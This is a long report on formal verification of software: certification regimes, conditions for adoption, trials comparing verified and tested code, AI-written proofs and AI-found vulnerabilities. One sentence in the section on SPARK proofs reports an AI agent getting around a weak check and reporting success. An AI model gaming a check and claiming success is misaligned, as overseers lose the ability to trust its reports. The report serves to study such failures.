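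Honeywell's SCOMP received the first A1 rating in 1984, and only a handful of products followed. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system meant to earn an A1 rating, then cancelled it in 1990 because it saw too few buyers and because export controls would have limited sales abroad. Evaluation was also slow, so a product could be out of date by the time it was certified. Military buyers, whose needs the Orange Book was supposed to reflect, often preferred cheaper systems with newer features.

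The comparable top grade in Europe, E6, suited smaller products better. Mondex was an electronic purse on a smart card, developed by a group of companies under the British bank NatWest. Anyone who could trick a card into increasing its balance could have created money. The software house Logica, with help from Oxford University, wrote formal models of the card and proved by hand that the design had the required security properties. As at Darlington, no machine checked the proofs. The work exposed a bug in a secondary protocol. The tests that E6 also required found no faults in the parts covered by the formal work, and in 1999 Mondex became the first product to reach the grade.

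Praxis built a related system, which issues certificates for smart cards, to the same grade. Amey puts the faults corrected under warranty at four per 100,000 lines of code. The customer had agreed that the formal specification would settle any dispute about what the system should do. Praxis could therefore promise to fix any departure from the specification for free, without fear that the customer would present new requirements as faults.

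The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced both sets of rules from the late 1990s. The highest of its seven levels requires a formally verified design. Again, only a handful of the thousands of certified products have reached that level, several of them data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Governments did little to reward the effort. They at first recognised each other's certificates only up to the fourth level, and since 2014 have done so for most products only up to the second. The United States moved away from the levels altogether, towards fixed lists of requirements for each type of product.

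America's National Security Agency (NSA) continued to experiment with formal methods. It asked Praxis to build Tokeneer, a system that controls access to a secure room, to find out whether they were practical. Jones and Thomas report that the NSA found no faults in the software and called the team's productivity the highest it had ever seen. Two interns learned enough to extend the system. The project led to no further NSA contracts for Praxis and no sales of its tools.

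### Eight conditions for a lasting requirement

People trying to explain why proof caught on in one industry and failed in another usually point to some of the same eight conditions. The table compares the four regimes on these conditions. Many entries are rough judgements because conditions varied from project to project.

| Condition | Railways | Civil aviation | British defence | Computer security |
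|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, stable specification | Yes, for keeping trains apart | Yes, for single routines | Depended on the equipment | Yes for smart cards, no for operating systems |
| Expert customer or regulator | RATP, few others | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Tools accepted as evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit for omitted tests | For component tests | Yes | Apparently none | None |
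| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long product life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Costly recalls | Yes | Yes | Yes | For smart cards |
| Trained people | Mainly in France | In a few companies | Scarce | Scarce |
| Result | Highly recommended | Accepted in place of some tests | Required, then dropped | Required for a grade that few sought |

The regimes where proof lasted are best distinguished from the others by whether developers could omit tests once they had a proof. Proof has lasted on the railways and in aviation, where it can replace tests, and has done badly where developers had to pay for both. SHOLIS went through both unit tests and proofs, although Amey thinks the results would have justified dropping most of the tests. Intel's engineers cited the cost of doing both as a reason for replacing tests with proof in the Core i7. The C-130J is a partial exception, since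 Lockheed saved money without being allowed to omit any required tests, but its managers could only have known that afterwards.

The security rules come close to an experiment on how the size of a specification affects proof, because the same kind of evaluators applied similar demands to operating systems and smart cards. A smart card does a few things and stays the same for years, whereas operating system buyers constantly want new features, each of which may require new proofs. Cards and data diodes reached the top level, but hardly any general-purpose system did. Cards are also expensive to replace once customers carry them, so the cost of recalls may explain some of the difference.

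Requiring proof seems to work only when the customer is an expert, but expertise is far from sufficient. RATP made B work in Paris, but the NSA knew at least as much about proof and still could not create a market for it. In Britain, the ministry's research laboratory at Malvern had developed some of the analysis tools that its suppliers used. The government privatised most of its defence laboratories in 2001, three years before it dropped the requirement. The timing suggests that privatisation contributed to that decision, but it is weak evidence.

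Experts also need to be involved early. The American company Westinghouse wrote about 100,000 lines of protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station without a formal specification, and the British regulator then decided that it needed formal verification. Analysts had to translate the documents into mathematics by hand. Jones and Thomas report that the team grew to more than 80 people and the work took until 1993 and cost £7 million. In its own review, the operator blamed the high cost largely on that translation and advised considering how a system will be reviewed while designing it, a lesson Canadians had already learned from Darlington.

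Long product life matters because proofs take a lot of work to set up but little to repeat, as Dassault's figures show. But product life can't explain the British retreat from proof, since warships and military aircraft stay in service for decades. Proof also needed accepted tools to succeed, but every regime had them in some form, so they don't explain why it succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

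Having few suppliers is a doubtful advantage. A regulator can train and supervise a handful of companies more easily than hundreds, and the railway and aviation suppliers could spread the cost of their tools over many projects. But a handful of companies can also unite in opposition more easily, as they did in Britain and on the IEC 61508 committee.

Jones and Thomas consider the shortage of trained people probably the most important difficulty in the early projects. Praxis found that a computer science graduate could begin reading specifications after a day of discrete mathematics and a four-day course, but learning to write good ones required working alongside people who already could. A group with these skills can easily disappear. Engineers at IBM's laboratory at Hursley, in the south of England, used Z on a major product for over ten years and shared a national award for it in 1992.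 By 2011 little trace of Z remained there, because its supporters had moved to other jobs and managers less friendly to it had taken over.

The list does not show whether practice or rule came first. RATP had trains running on partly proved software before there was a railway standard, and Airbus used unit proof before DO-333 allowed it, so both committees had working examples to look at. The Ministry of Defence's 00-55 and the Orange Book set out their demands first, in the hope that suppliers would catch up. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a committee has a better chance of making proof a lasting practice after at least one large company has found it worthwhile. A dramatic failure does not provide that experience, and Jones and Thomas name no accident that led to 00-55.

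### American policy since 2025

The United States is now trying to produce such examples. In January 2025, its cybersecurity agency and several defence bodies called for a national effort to close the gap between the software people can build and the software they can understand. Later that year, DARPA, the military's research agency, launched a Resilient Software Systems Accelerator. The Defense Department says the accelerator will give seed funding to developers of formal tools who work with defence companies and measure how much effort the tools take.

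DARPA also offers to pay for a comparison. A team of friendly attackers tries to break into an existing system, engineers rebuild parts of it with formal methods, and the attackers try again. Each of the armed services is to do this on its own system, and the Air Force is starting with software on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Attackers may do worse the second time partly because engineers have fixed the flaws found in the first round, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the proofs unless someone accounts for those fixes. It should still provide cost figures, which the railway managers in Mazzanti's report said they lacked.

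The programme works on several of the eight conditions at once, including tools, trained people and expert customers, but does less about credit for proofs. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that formal methods simplify the process of getting an "authority to operate", the approval a military system needs before it can be used. If approving officials began to waive tests for software with proofs, suppliers would have an incentive like the one DO-333 created. The announcement doesn't promise such waivers or oblige anyone to use formal methods, and Michael described the aim as inspiring widespread adoption.

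RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) is more urgent in tone, because AI has shortened the time attackers need to find and exploit a weakness. It proposes technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, at which practitioners would review AI's ability to analyse code and write voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. Nothing binding appears to have followed by early December 2026, and an American company that sells ordinary software still has no general duty to prove anything about it.

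## Measured comparisons of tested and formally verified software

DARPA's plan to attack a system, rebuild it with formal methods and attack it again has precedents. For more than fifteen years, researchers have fuzzed, reviewed and tried to break into verified software to find flaws that the proofs had missed. They have usually found some, and these were usually outside what the proofs covered.

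### Random programs for C compilers

Compiler faults are hard to notice because the source code can be correct while the compiled program misbehaves. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr spent three years looking for them, as they describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs with each other, so they needed no specification. If most versions printed 17 and one printed 12, the compiler behind the 12 probably had a bug.

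"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 new bugs found with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source C compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code says. CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, which reads and simplifies the source and which the proof did not cover. Another fault came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that had to fit inside an instruction. After the developers fixed these faults, CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong code, despite about six years of processor time.

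CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places for mistakes, which may explain part of the result. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Csmith found faults in the optimising stages of all the other compilers.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps the same data on several computers, which have to agree on it even when some fail. The rules for reaching agreement are easy to get wrong, and the builders of all three prototypes had proved their rules correct.

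Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, a Verdi server that crashed while replacing its saved copy of the data could lose the data. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. The tool bugs worry methodologists most, since a faulty tool can report that a program has been proved when it hasn't. None of the bugs was in the rules the servers use to reach agreement, although such bugs are common even in mature unverified systems.

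The prototypes had hardly any users, so their unfinished outer layers are unsurprising. The bug count is also weak evidence of how often a verified system would fail in service. The study is more useful as a guide to testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the assumptions made where the proved and unproved parts meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Intel's engineers had similarly turned the assumptions of their proofs into checks.

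### An attacker on board a helicopter

DARPA's earlier trial was part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012. Its main aircraft were a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Early on, hired attackers took over the original quadcopter through its radio link. Engineers then rebuilt the software. On the helicopter, they ran the mission computer's programs on the seL4 kernel to keep the programs isolated from one another, and rewrote flight-control code in languages that rule out common memory errors.

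The attackers had six weeks and the source code. On the helicopter, they also started with control of the partition that ran the camera, as if they had already broken in. They could crash that partition but could not escape it or disrupt the flight.

This was a demanding test, because few real attackers begin with so much help, but it is weak as a measurement. If the whole attempt counts as one trial, the formula for clean test records gives 1 − 0.05^(1/1), so the result only rules out the attackers' chance of success being above 95%. The engineers had also both divided the software into partitions and used a kernel with a proof that its partitions were secure. To separate the effects of these two changes, DARPA would have needed a third helicopter with the same partitions on an ordinary, well-tested kernel.

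### 105 million runs against a compression library

AI agents can now do this kind of testing in a weekend. In early 2026, ten agents wrote lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for two programs that left the data unchanged, so the project also needed theorems about the compression format.

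In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from the library before giving it to a Claude agent, in case the agent gave up early on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known faults in the standard zlib library.

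The verified code had no memory errors. No theorems covered the code that reads archive headers, and that code had a fault. It used the size given in the header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold in one word, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. Bentley's binary search had the same kind of overflow, but this one was in the code that the verified program runs on, and it affected every version of Lean up to that point.

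kirancodes calls the clean result for the verified code the remarkable one. It is a good result, but the proofs may deserve only part of the credit. Lean is a language that prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem, so an unverified library in Lean might also have survived, and nobody fuzzed one for comparison. The tools also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right data back.

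A customer who buys a commercial "verified" library would also find it hard to tell which parts the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software considers two faults in the library hpke-rs the most severe. One reused a number that a cipher must use only once, and the other could expose old messages if a key leaked. The two companies are in a bitter dispute, and Symbolic Software's side is that Cryspen blocked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, then adopted its fixes.

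A program can also meet its proof obligations and still be wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK together with its proofs. One post-quantum routine passed although it was correct for only one of the standard's parameter sets. Another swapped parts of a key calculation and still met every obligation, because the specification didn't rule that out. In one case an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) relies on the proof checker to reject any nonsense that a language model invents, but the checker doesn't verify the specification or the scripts that control when it runs.

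### Writing down the rule

Many developers now have AI models review their code, which is far quicker than proving it correct. Category Labs tried to find out what such reviews miss. It develops Monad, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions first and carry them out slightly later, so they accept a payment based on a balance that is three blocks old. So that people can still pay their fees, the system stops other spending from reducing an account below 10 units of the currency, with some exceptions.

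In the original design, the program checked only the account that sent a transaction. Suppose Alice has 12 units and sends a transaction with a fee of 1. Just before it runs, Bob's transaction triggers code that has authority over Alice's account and moves all 12 units out of it. The program checks Bob's balance and finds nothing wrong. Alice then cannot pay the fee, and the whole chain stops.

The engineers found this fault in July 2025, before anyone had written the code, while trying to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. They had to show that no earlier transaction could empty Alice's account, but Bob's could. The proof took four person-weeks by hand. In June 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same design document to review. It missed the fault but found a subtler one.

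The results for a different fault were mixed. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in a review but found it while attempting a proof in Rocq, a proof checker like Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro also missed it until it read an old proof of another design. But GPT-5.4 found it through review alone that month, as did Opus 4.8 in June.

One fault in the finished C++ code had already crashed a computer on the test network, but Opus 4.8 could not find it in repeated reviews of the code. The model produced a false proof when given a formal specification and asked to sketch a proof, but found the fault when asked to look for a counterexample to the same specification. Engineers at Category Labs now write the specification, ask for counterexamples and repair the design before asking for a proof, because an agent may otherwise spend days trying to prove something false.

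Still, finding some faults does seem to require the proof. One routine read two 32-byte blocks that were adjacent in memory as if they were a single block. The C++ standard forbids reaching one block through the other, and a compiler may produce wrong code because it assumes that programs follow this rule. Opus 4.8 missed the fault even after a hint to look for violations of the standard. The proof could not be completed while the fault remained, because the mathematical model of C++ has no rule that allows such a read.

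Category Labs says its sample is too small for firm conclusions. The sample also favours proof, because most of the examples are faults that the proof work found. A fairer comparison would start from a list of faults found without using either method.

Anthropic ran a test with 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5, which tried four methods, three times per bug. In half the trials the model was given only the code, and in the other half it was also given the rule that the code broke.

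| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof, without a proof checker | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which runs code on variables | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Knowing the rule mattered much more than the choice between review and proof. Fuzzing did badly because a logic bug usually gives a wrong answer without a crash, and a fuzzer has no right answer to compare it with.

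The second column overstates the results a developer could expect, though. The researchers knew each bug when they wrote the rule, while a developer has to write dozens of rules without knowing which one the code breaks. Some models had also read about the older bugs in training. Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine by review.

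### From person-years to weeks

seL4 is the usual reference point for the effort that proof requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, or about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. Klein and colleagues, who did the work, reported in 2009 that about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. They also reported that the proof step connecting the C code to the detailed design exposed 160 bugs, of which tests, early use and static analysis had found only 16. The CompCert compiler needed only eight lines of proof per line of code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

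At first, AI gradually reduced the time and effort that proofs required. An engineer at Amazon Web Services (2026) gave Claude the finished proof of a routine from ML-KEM and asked for a proof of its counterpart in ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. Claude wrote a draft, the engineer corrected it with Claude's help, and the proofs took two weeks. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that a proof about the Move programming language took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The estimate comes from people who like the tool, and nobody did the same proof without AI for comparison.

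Three developers spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system later produced a new proof of the same library without changing the code. The system started from statements of what the main functions should do and a fixed collection of trusted mathematical facts, so it didn't repeat quite all of the human work.

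*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports an average verification cost of a few dollars per line of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, seL4 cost about $460 per line, roughly a hundred times as much. This comparison favors AI, because the newer figure varies with the AI model used and so probably covers only the fees for running agents, not the pay of the engineers who wrote the specifications. Operating-system code is also harder to prove correct than cryptographic routines, which have published standards.

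Two much larger projects followed in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs, made with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described Google DeepMind's proof about libsignal, the encryption code used by the messaging app Signal.

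| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V processors | libsignal, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors |
| Property proved | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Secrecy of the opening exchange of keys, authentication, and protection of messages before and after a break-in |
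| Length of the proofs | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |
| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean |
| Main assumptions | Inputs under 64 MB, a single thread, and accurate models of the processor and Linux | 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, and low-level cryptography that works as described |
| Not covered | Whether the output is right, and other ways of calling the library | The rest of the app, the phone, and builds for other processors |

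Anthropic's agents started from fuzz tests. Each library in Google's OSS-Fuzz service has small programs, called entry points, that pass raw input to the library to check whether it crashes. Claude turned these programs into specifications, so a test that had tried many inputs became a theorem about all inputs up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits.

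Fuzzers had missed some of the faults because these appear only under specific conditions. RBC-Ukraine lists one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers tend to use small inputs, which run faster. Another fault depended on the order in which a program opened and closed files. Claude also repaired faults and then proved the repaired version correct.

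However, the theorem proves little about whether a library works correctly, since one that returned a blank picture for every photograph would satisfy it. The property it proves requires no knowledge of what a library is for, which is why it could be applied to so many libraries. The proof is also specific to RISC-V instructions and doesn't automatically carry over to the Arm or Intel-type processors in most phones and computers.

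DeepMind's theorem covers much less code but proves much more about it. For example, it covers forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Even if all nine authors worked on it full time, that is about nine person-months, compared with 240 for seL4. But Google has not disclosed the computing cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, and earlier proofs by Signal's own developers made the work faster.

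The agents' proofs found no new vulnerability in Signal. To show that the method would detect one, the researchers put two old, long-fixed bugs back into the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. These tests don't show how the method would handle a flaw that nobody had thought to specify.

Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to read the 26,000 trusted lines, three times as many as in seL4 itself. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as saying they put most of their effort into specifications, because once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove".

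### Small programs, carefully chosen

Developers don't choose programs for verification at random. seL4 is tiny for a kernel, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines. seL4's developers were already unusually careful programmers, and they designed it for proof. If such a program has few faults, its size and its developers are partly responsible. The same applies to the software in the C-130J and the Paris trains.

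The AI projects have weakened this connection but not removed it. Anthropic and DeepMind both proved properties of existing code that had not been written with proof in mind. But the 123 libraries come from a service with more than a thousand projects, and they were already among the best-tested code in the world. Libraries with awkward features, such as several threads running at once, were out of scope. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor suggests concentrating on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, as the lower-risk investment. That seems a sensible policy, but it means that the evidence on verified software will continue to come from small programs for some time.

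An experiment could fix this. Researchers would list a few hundred similar libraries, randomly choose half for verification, spend the same amount of money on extra tests and reviews for the other half, and count the serious faults that outsiders report in each group over the next few years. Nobody could have afforded this when a proof took several person-years. At a few dollars per line, verifying a 10,000-line library would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a government or a large company could now fund the experiment.

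### More flaws than maintainers can fix

The same models that write proofs also find flaws, much faster than people repair them. By 2 November 2026, according to its public count, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in all. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real.

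Companies that sell formal verification argue that patching is not enough, as in Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Each patch removes one flaw, while a proof that a program never writes outside its memory rules out every flaw of that kind, including those nobody has found. If attackers can find flaws as easily as defenders, a defender who relies on patches has to find and fix each flaw before an attacker exploits it.

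The 12% overstates the problem in one way, because Anthropic added thousands of findings to its public list in the autumn and many maintainers had only weeks to respond. The share of reports patched within, say, 90 days would be a better measure.

In other ways the results are worse than Anthropic's count suggests. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a recount by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Among the 7,349 entries on the public list, Garrity found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn reports and only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic also counts fixes that maintainers released without publishing an advisory, which may explain its higher figure. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports.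 Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

Maintainers would still have some of this work with formal proof. When a proof fails, there is still a fault to repair, and somebody has to decide whether the AI's repair is acceptable. Somebody also has to read the specification, probably the same overworked maintainer. Proof would reduce their work later if the proved code stopped producing new reports. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens, because the large AI-written proofs are only weeks old.

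Developers can also expose less code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* gives the example of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the feature was switched on. After Anthropic's report, the developers made about 20% of the code reachable only after login. Like a hardware lock, this protects against faults that nobody has identified, without a specification or a patch for each fault.

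### Audited smart contracts

Smart contracts should be the best place to measure what audits achieve. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Anyone can call it, its developers often cannot change it, and every theft is public. Many projects pay for several audits and publish the reports.

In March 2023, the lending service Euler lost about $197 million after ten audits by six firms. The fault was in a function the developers had added later, so most of the auditors had never seen it. Sherlock, which had reviewed that change and also sold cover against losses, accepted a $4.5 million claim. The attacker later returned nearly all of the money. The auditors who approved the earlier version were not wrong about it, but their reports stayed on the website after the code changed.

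Balancer's contracts let people trade one token for another from a common pool. On 3 November 2025, attackers took about $128 million from one type of pool, even though four firms had audited the contracts eleven times in total. One of the firms, Certora, sells formal verification tools.

The fault was a rounding error. Before each trade the contract multiplied token amounts by a conversion rate and rounded the result down. Rounding down removes less than one unit, which is harmless with ordinary amounts but significant with tiny ones. For example, at an invented rate of 1.1, nine units become 9.9, which rounds down to 9, an error of 9%. The attackers first reduced a pool's balance to a few units, then made dozens of tiny trades in one transaction. The errors added up, so the contract priced the pool's shares too low, and the attackers bought them cheaply and exchanged them for the real tokens.

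An auditor who looked at one trade would have seen an error of less than one unit. Trail of Bits, another of the four firms, had raised a rounding problem in a related type of pool in 2021. A proof could have ruled out the theft if someone had specified that no sequence of trades may lower the value behind each share. This natural rule for a pool is easier to state than to prove, because rounding slightly breaks a rule that holds in exact arithmetic. The engineers would have had to decide how much loss to tolerate, and in doing so would probably have asked what happens when the balance is close to zero.

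These two cases show that many audits together can miss an expensive fault, but they don't show how often audited contracts fail. Simply comparing audited contracts with unaudited ones would be misleading, because contracts that hold a lot of money are more likely to be audited and also more likely to be attacked. If 10 of 1,000 audited contracts lost money in a year and only 5 of 1,000 unaudited ones did, the audits might still have prevented many thefts, because the unaudited contracts might have held too little to be worth attacking. A useful study would compare contracts that held similar sums, and would record the exact version of the code each auditor read and which properties anyone had proved.

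Audits can also discourage improvement. While working on its proof, Category Labs found a simpler fee reserve design that let people spend more freely and had proofs less than half as long. It has not adopted the design, partly because the idea came after the launch audits had finished.

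## Surveys and studies of many failures

Most companies don't use proof, even for small critical programs, where it has worked well. Researchers have been asking engineers about this since the early 1990s, but mostly engineers who already liked formal methods. Other researchers, who study how companies and governments respond to failures, have paid hardly any attention to proof.

### Users' reports on time, cost and quality

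For *Formal Methods*, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues gathered data between November 2007 and December 2008 on 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. The data came from people who had worked on the projects in 56 cases and from publications in the other six. Transport and finance were the largest groups.

| Effect of formal methods on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
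| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Five times as many projects reported lower costs as reported higher costs, but that ratio comes from only about 27 projects. Few teams seem to have measured the difference. One respondent presumed that maintenance had become much cheaper, but admitted that this depended on assumed fault rates for conventional software.

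The researchers found the projects through publications, mailing lists and their own contacts, and they expected people who saw no value in formal methods to be under-represented. In a short account, *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, the same team (Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues) warn that the review is "not a statistical survey". No respondent ruled out using a similar method again, which is what one would expect if disappointed users had ignored the questionnaire.

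In about 85% of the responses, the project staff already had some experience with formal methods, so the figures are a poor guide to how much effort a newcomer would need. Steven Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that Rockwell Collins's first attempt to prove a processor's instructions correct took 308 hours per instruction, while the next processor took about 38. The second chip was simpler and its designers had planned for proof, so experience explains only part of the drop. Still, a company that first tried proof after an accident would probably need closer to 308 hours per instruction, and its customers would have to wait while it did the work.

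### Motives and obstacles

In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) asked 216 people about their past and intended use of formal methods. In every named field of application, more respondents intended to use them than had used them before. But respondents may not act on their intentions, and only 1% or 2% of the people the survey reached replied. Respondents rated scaling up to large systems and the shortage of skills as the toughest obstacles. Many of the obstacles had already appeared in a British survey published in 1993.

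In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey of 216 people, regulators were a minor reason for using formal methods, well behind personal interest. Gleirscher and Marmsoler think regulators might matter much more if standards required these methods instead of recommending them. Craigen and colleagues had found regulators more important in their 1993 study, which the Naval Research Laboratory published partly to inform decisions on standards. The difference is probably due to the samples. Craigen's twelve cases included the Darlington nuclear plant and the Paris trains, where an authority could keep the product out of service, while many of the survey respondents had used formal methods mainly at universities.

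*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) surveyed 130 specialists, from 170 who were hand-picked and invited. When asked what limits wider use in industry, 72% chose engineers' lack of training and 67% chose the limitations of academic tools. Only 27% chose high cost without immediate benefit, and 13% thought that other approaches to quality worked better, an answer that specialists in formal methods are unlikely to give. Even so, when asked at which stages of development formal methods help most, they chose generating test cases most often (78%), while 45% chose certifying the finished code.

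Garavel and colleagues also asked who could best spread formal methods in industry. Universities and research institutes came first, but the list of answers didn't include governments or certification authorities, which a few experts added in the comments. The survey therefore can't show how much the experts expected from regulation.

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports interviews with 31 people in American aerospace, including some who set or apply the rules. The US Air Force paid for the study. The interviewers chose people with a known interest or experience in formal methods. Eleven of the 31 worked for Rockwell Collins, Davis's employer, and one worked for the FAA. Lack of education was the most common complaint. Interviewees commented seven times that decision makers saw no advantage in formal methods over testing, and four times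 that proof earned no certification credit. There was also doubt whether a certificate based on formal analysis would stand up in court. Four comments called for new contracts to require formal methods. One suggested publicising products that had gone into service with defects that these methods could have caught.

More recent studies have the same bias. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct, 17 of whom help develop the tools they use. In 22 of the 29 interviews they analysed, the interviewee named how critical the software was as a main reason to use proof, and in 11 the interviewee named the need for well-defined requirements. They also found that keeping proofs up to date as the software changes is a major barrier. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents had rated this the least difficult of seven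 obstacles, but many of them used automatic techniques. An engineer can rerun those after a change, while a proof that a person has guided step by step may need rewriting.

Other samples are narrower still. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven users of one commercial tool and concluded that the tool hardly disrupted their work. One author works for the company that sells it. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) used a questionnaire sent first to students on a formal methods course, then to the researchers' professional contacts and contributors to a verification language.

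*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of practitioners with a study of real faults in systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. (These are not proofs that a program is correct.) A fault in such a system can let an attacker forge money. Of the 200 practitioners contacted, 48 replied. They wanted formal verification and other tools with clear guarantees, provided the tools took less work to fit into a project.

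The researchers then ran six automatic tools, some of them based on formal verification, on 70 known faults. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, the tools together found 32 of the faults. In complete projects, they found only 11 of the 56 faults that could still be tested. They found none of the faults in the basic design of a circuit, which is the set of equations that the technique relies on. Engineers who want proof after a failure may therefore find no tool that would have caught it.

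None of these surveys reports how many users turned to formal methods because something had gone wrong.

### What companies change after an incident

Many companies write a report after each serious incident, listing things to change, but few publish these reports, so researchers usually have to work inside a single company. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Faults in code or configuration caused about 40% of them. Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without correcting code or configuration, for example by restoring an earlier version or sending traffic to other machines. Among the improvements proposed afterwards, better testing was more common than better monitoring.

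Like CrowdStrike's staged release, restoring an earlier version is attractive because it works before anyone understands the fault. But Microsoft can change Teams in minutes because it runs the software on its own computers. Intel could not do that with a Pentium, so a study of chips or medical implants might find a different mix of remedies.

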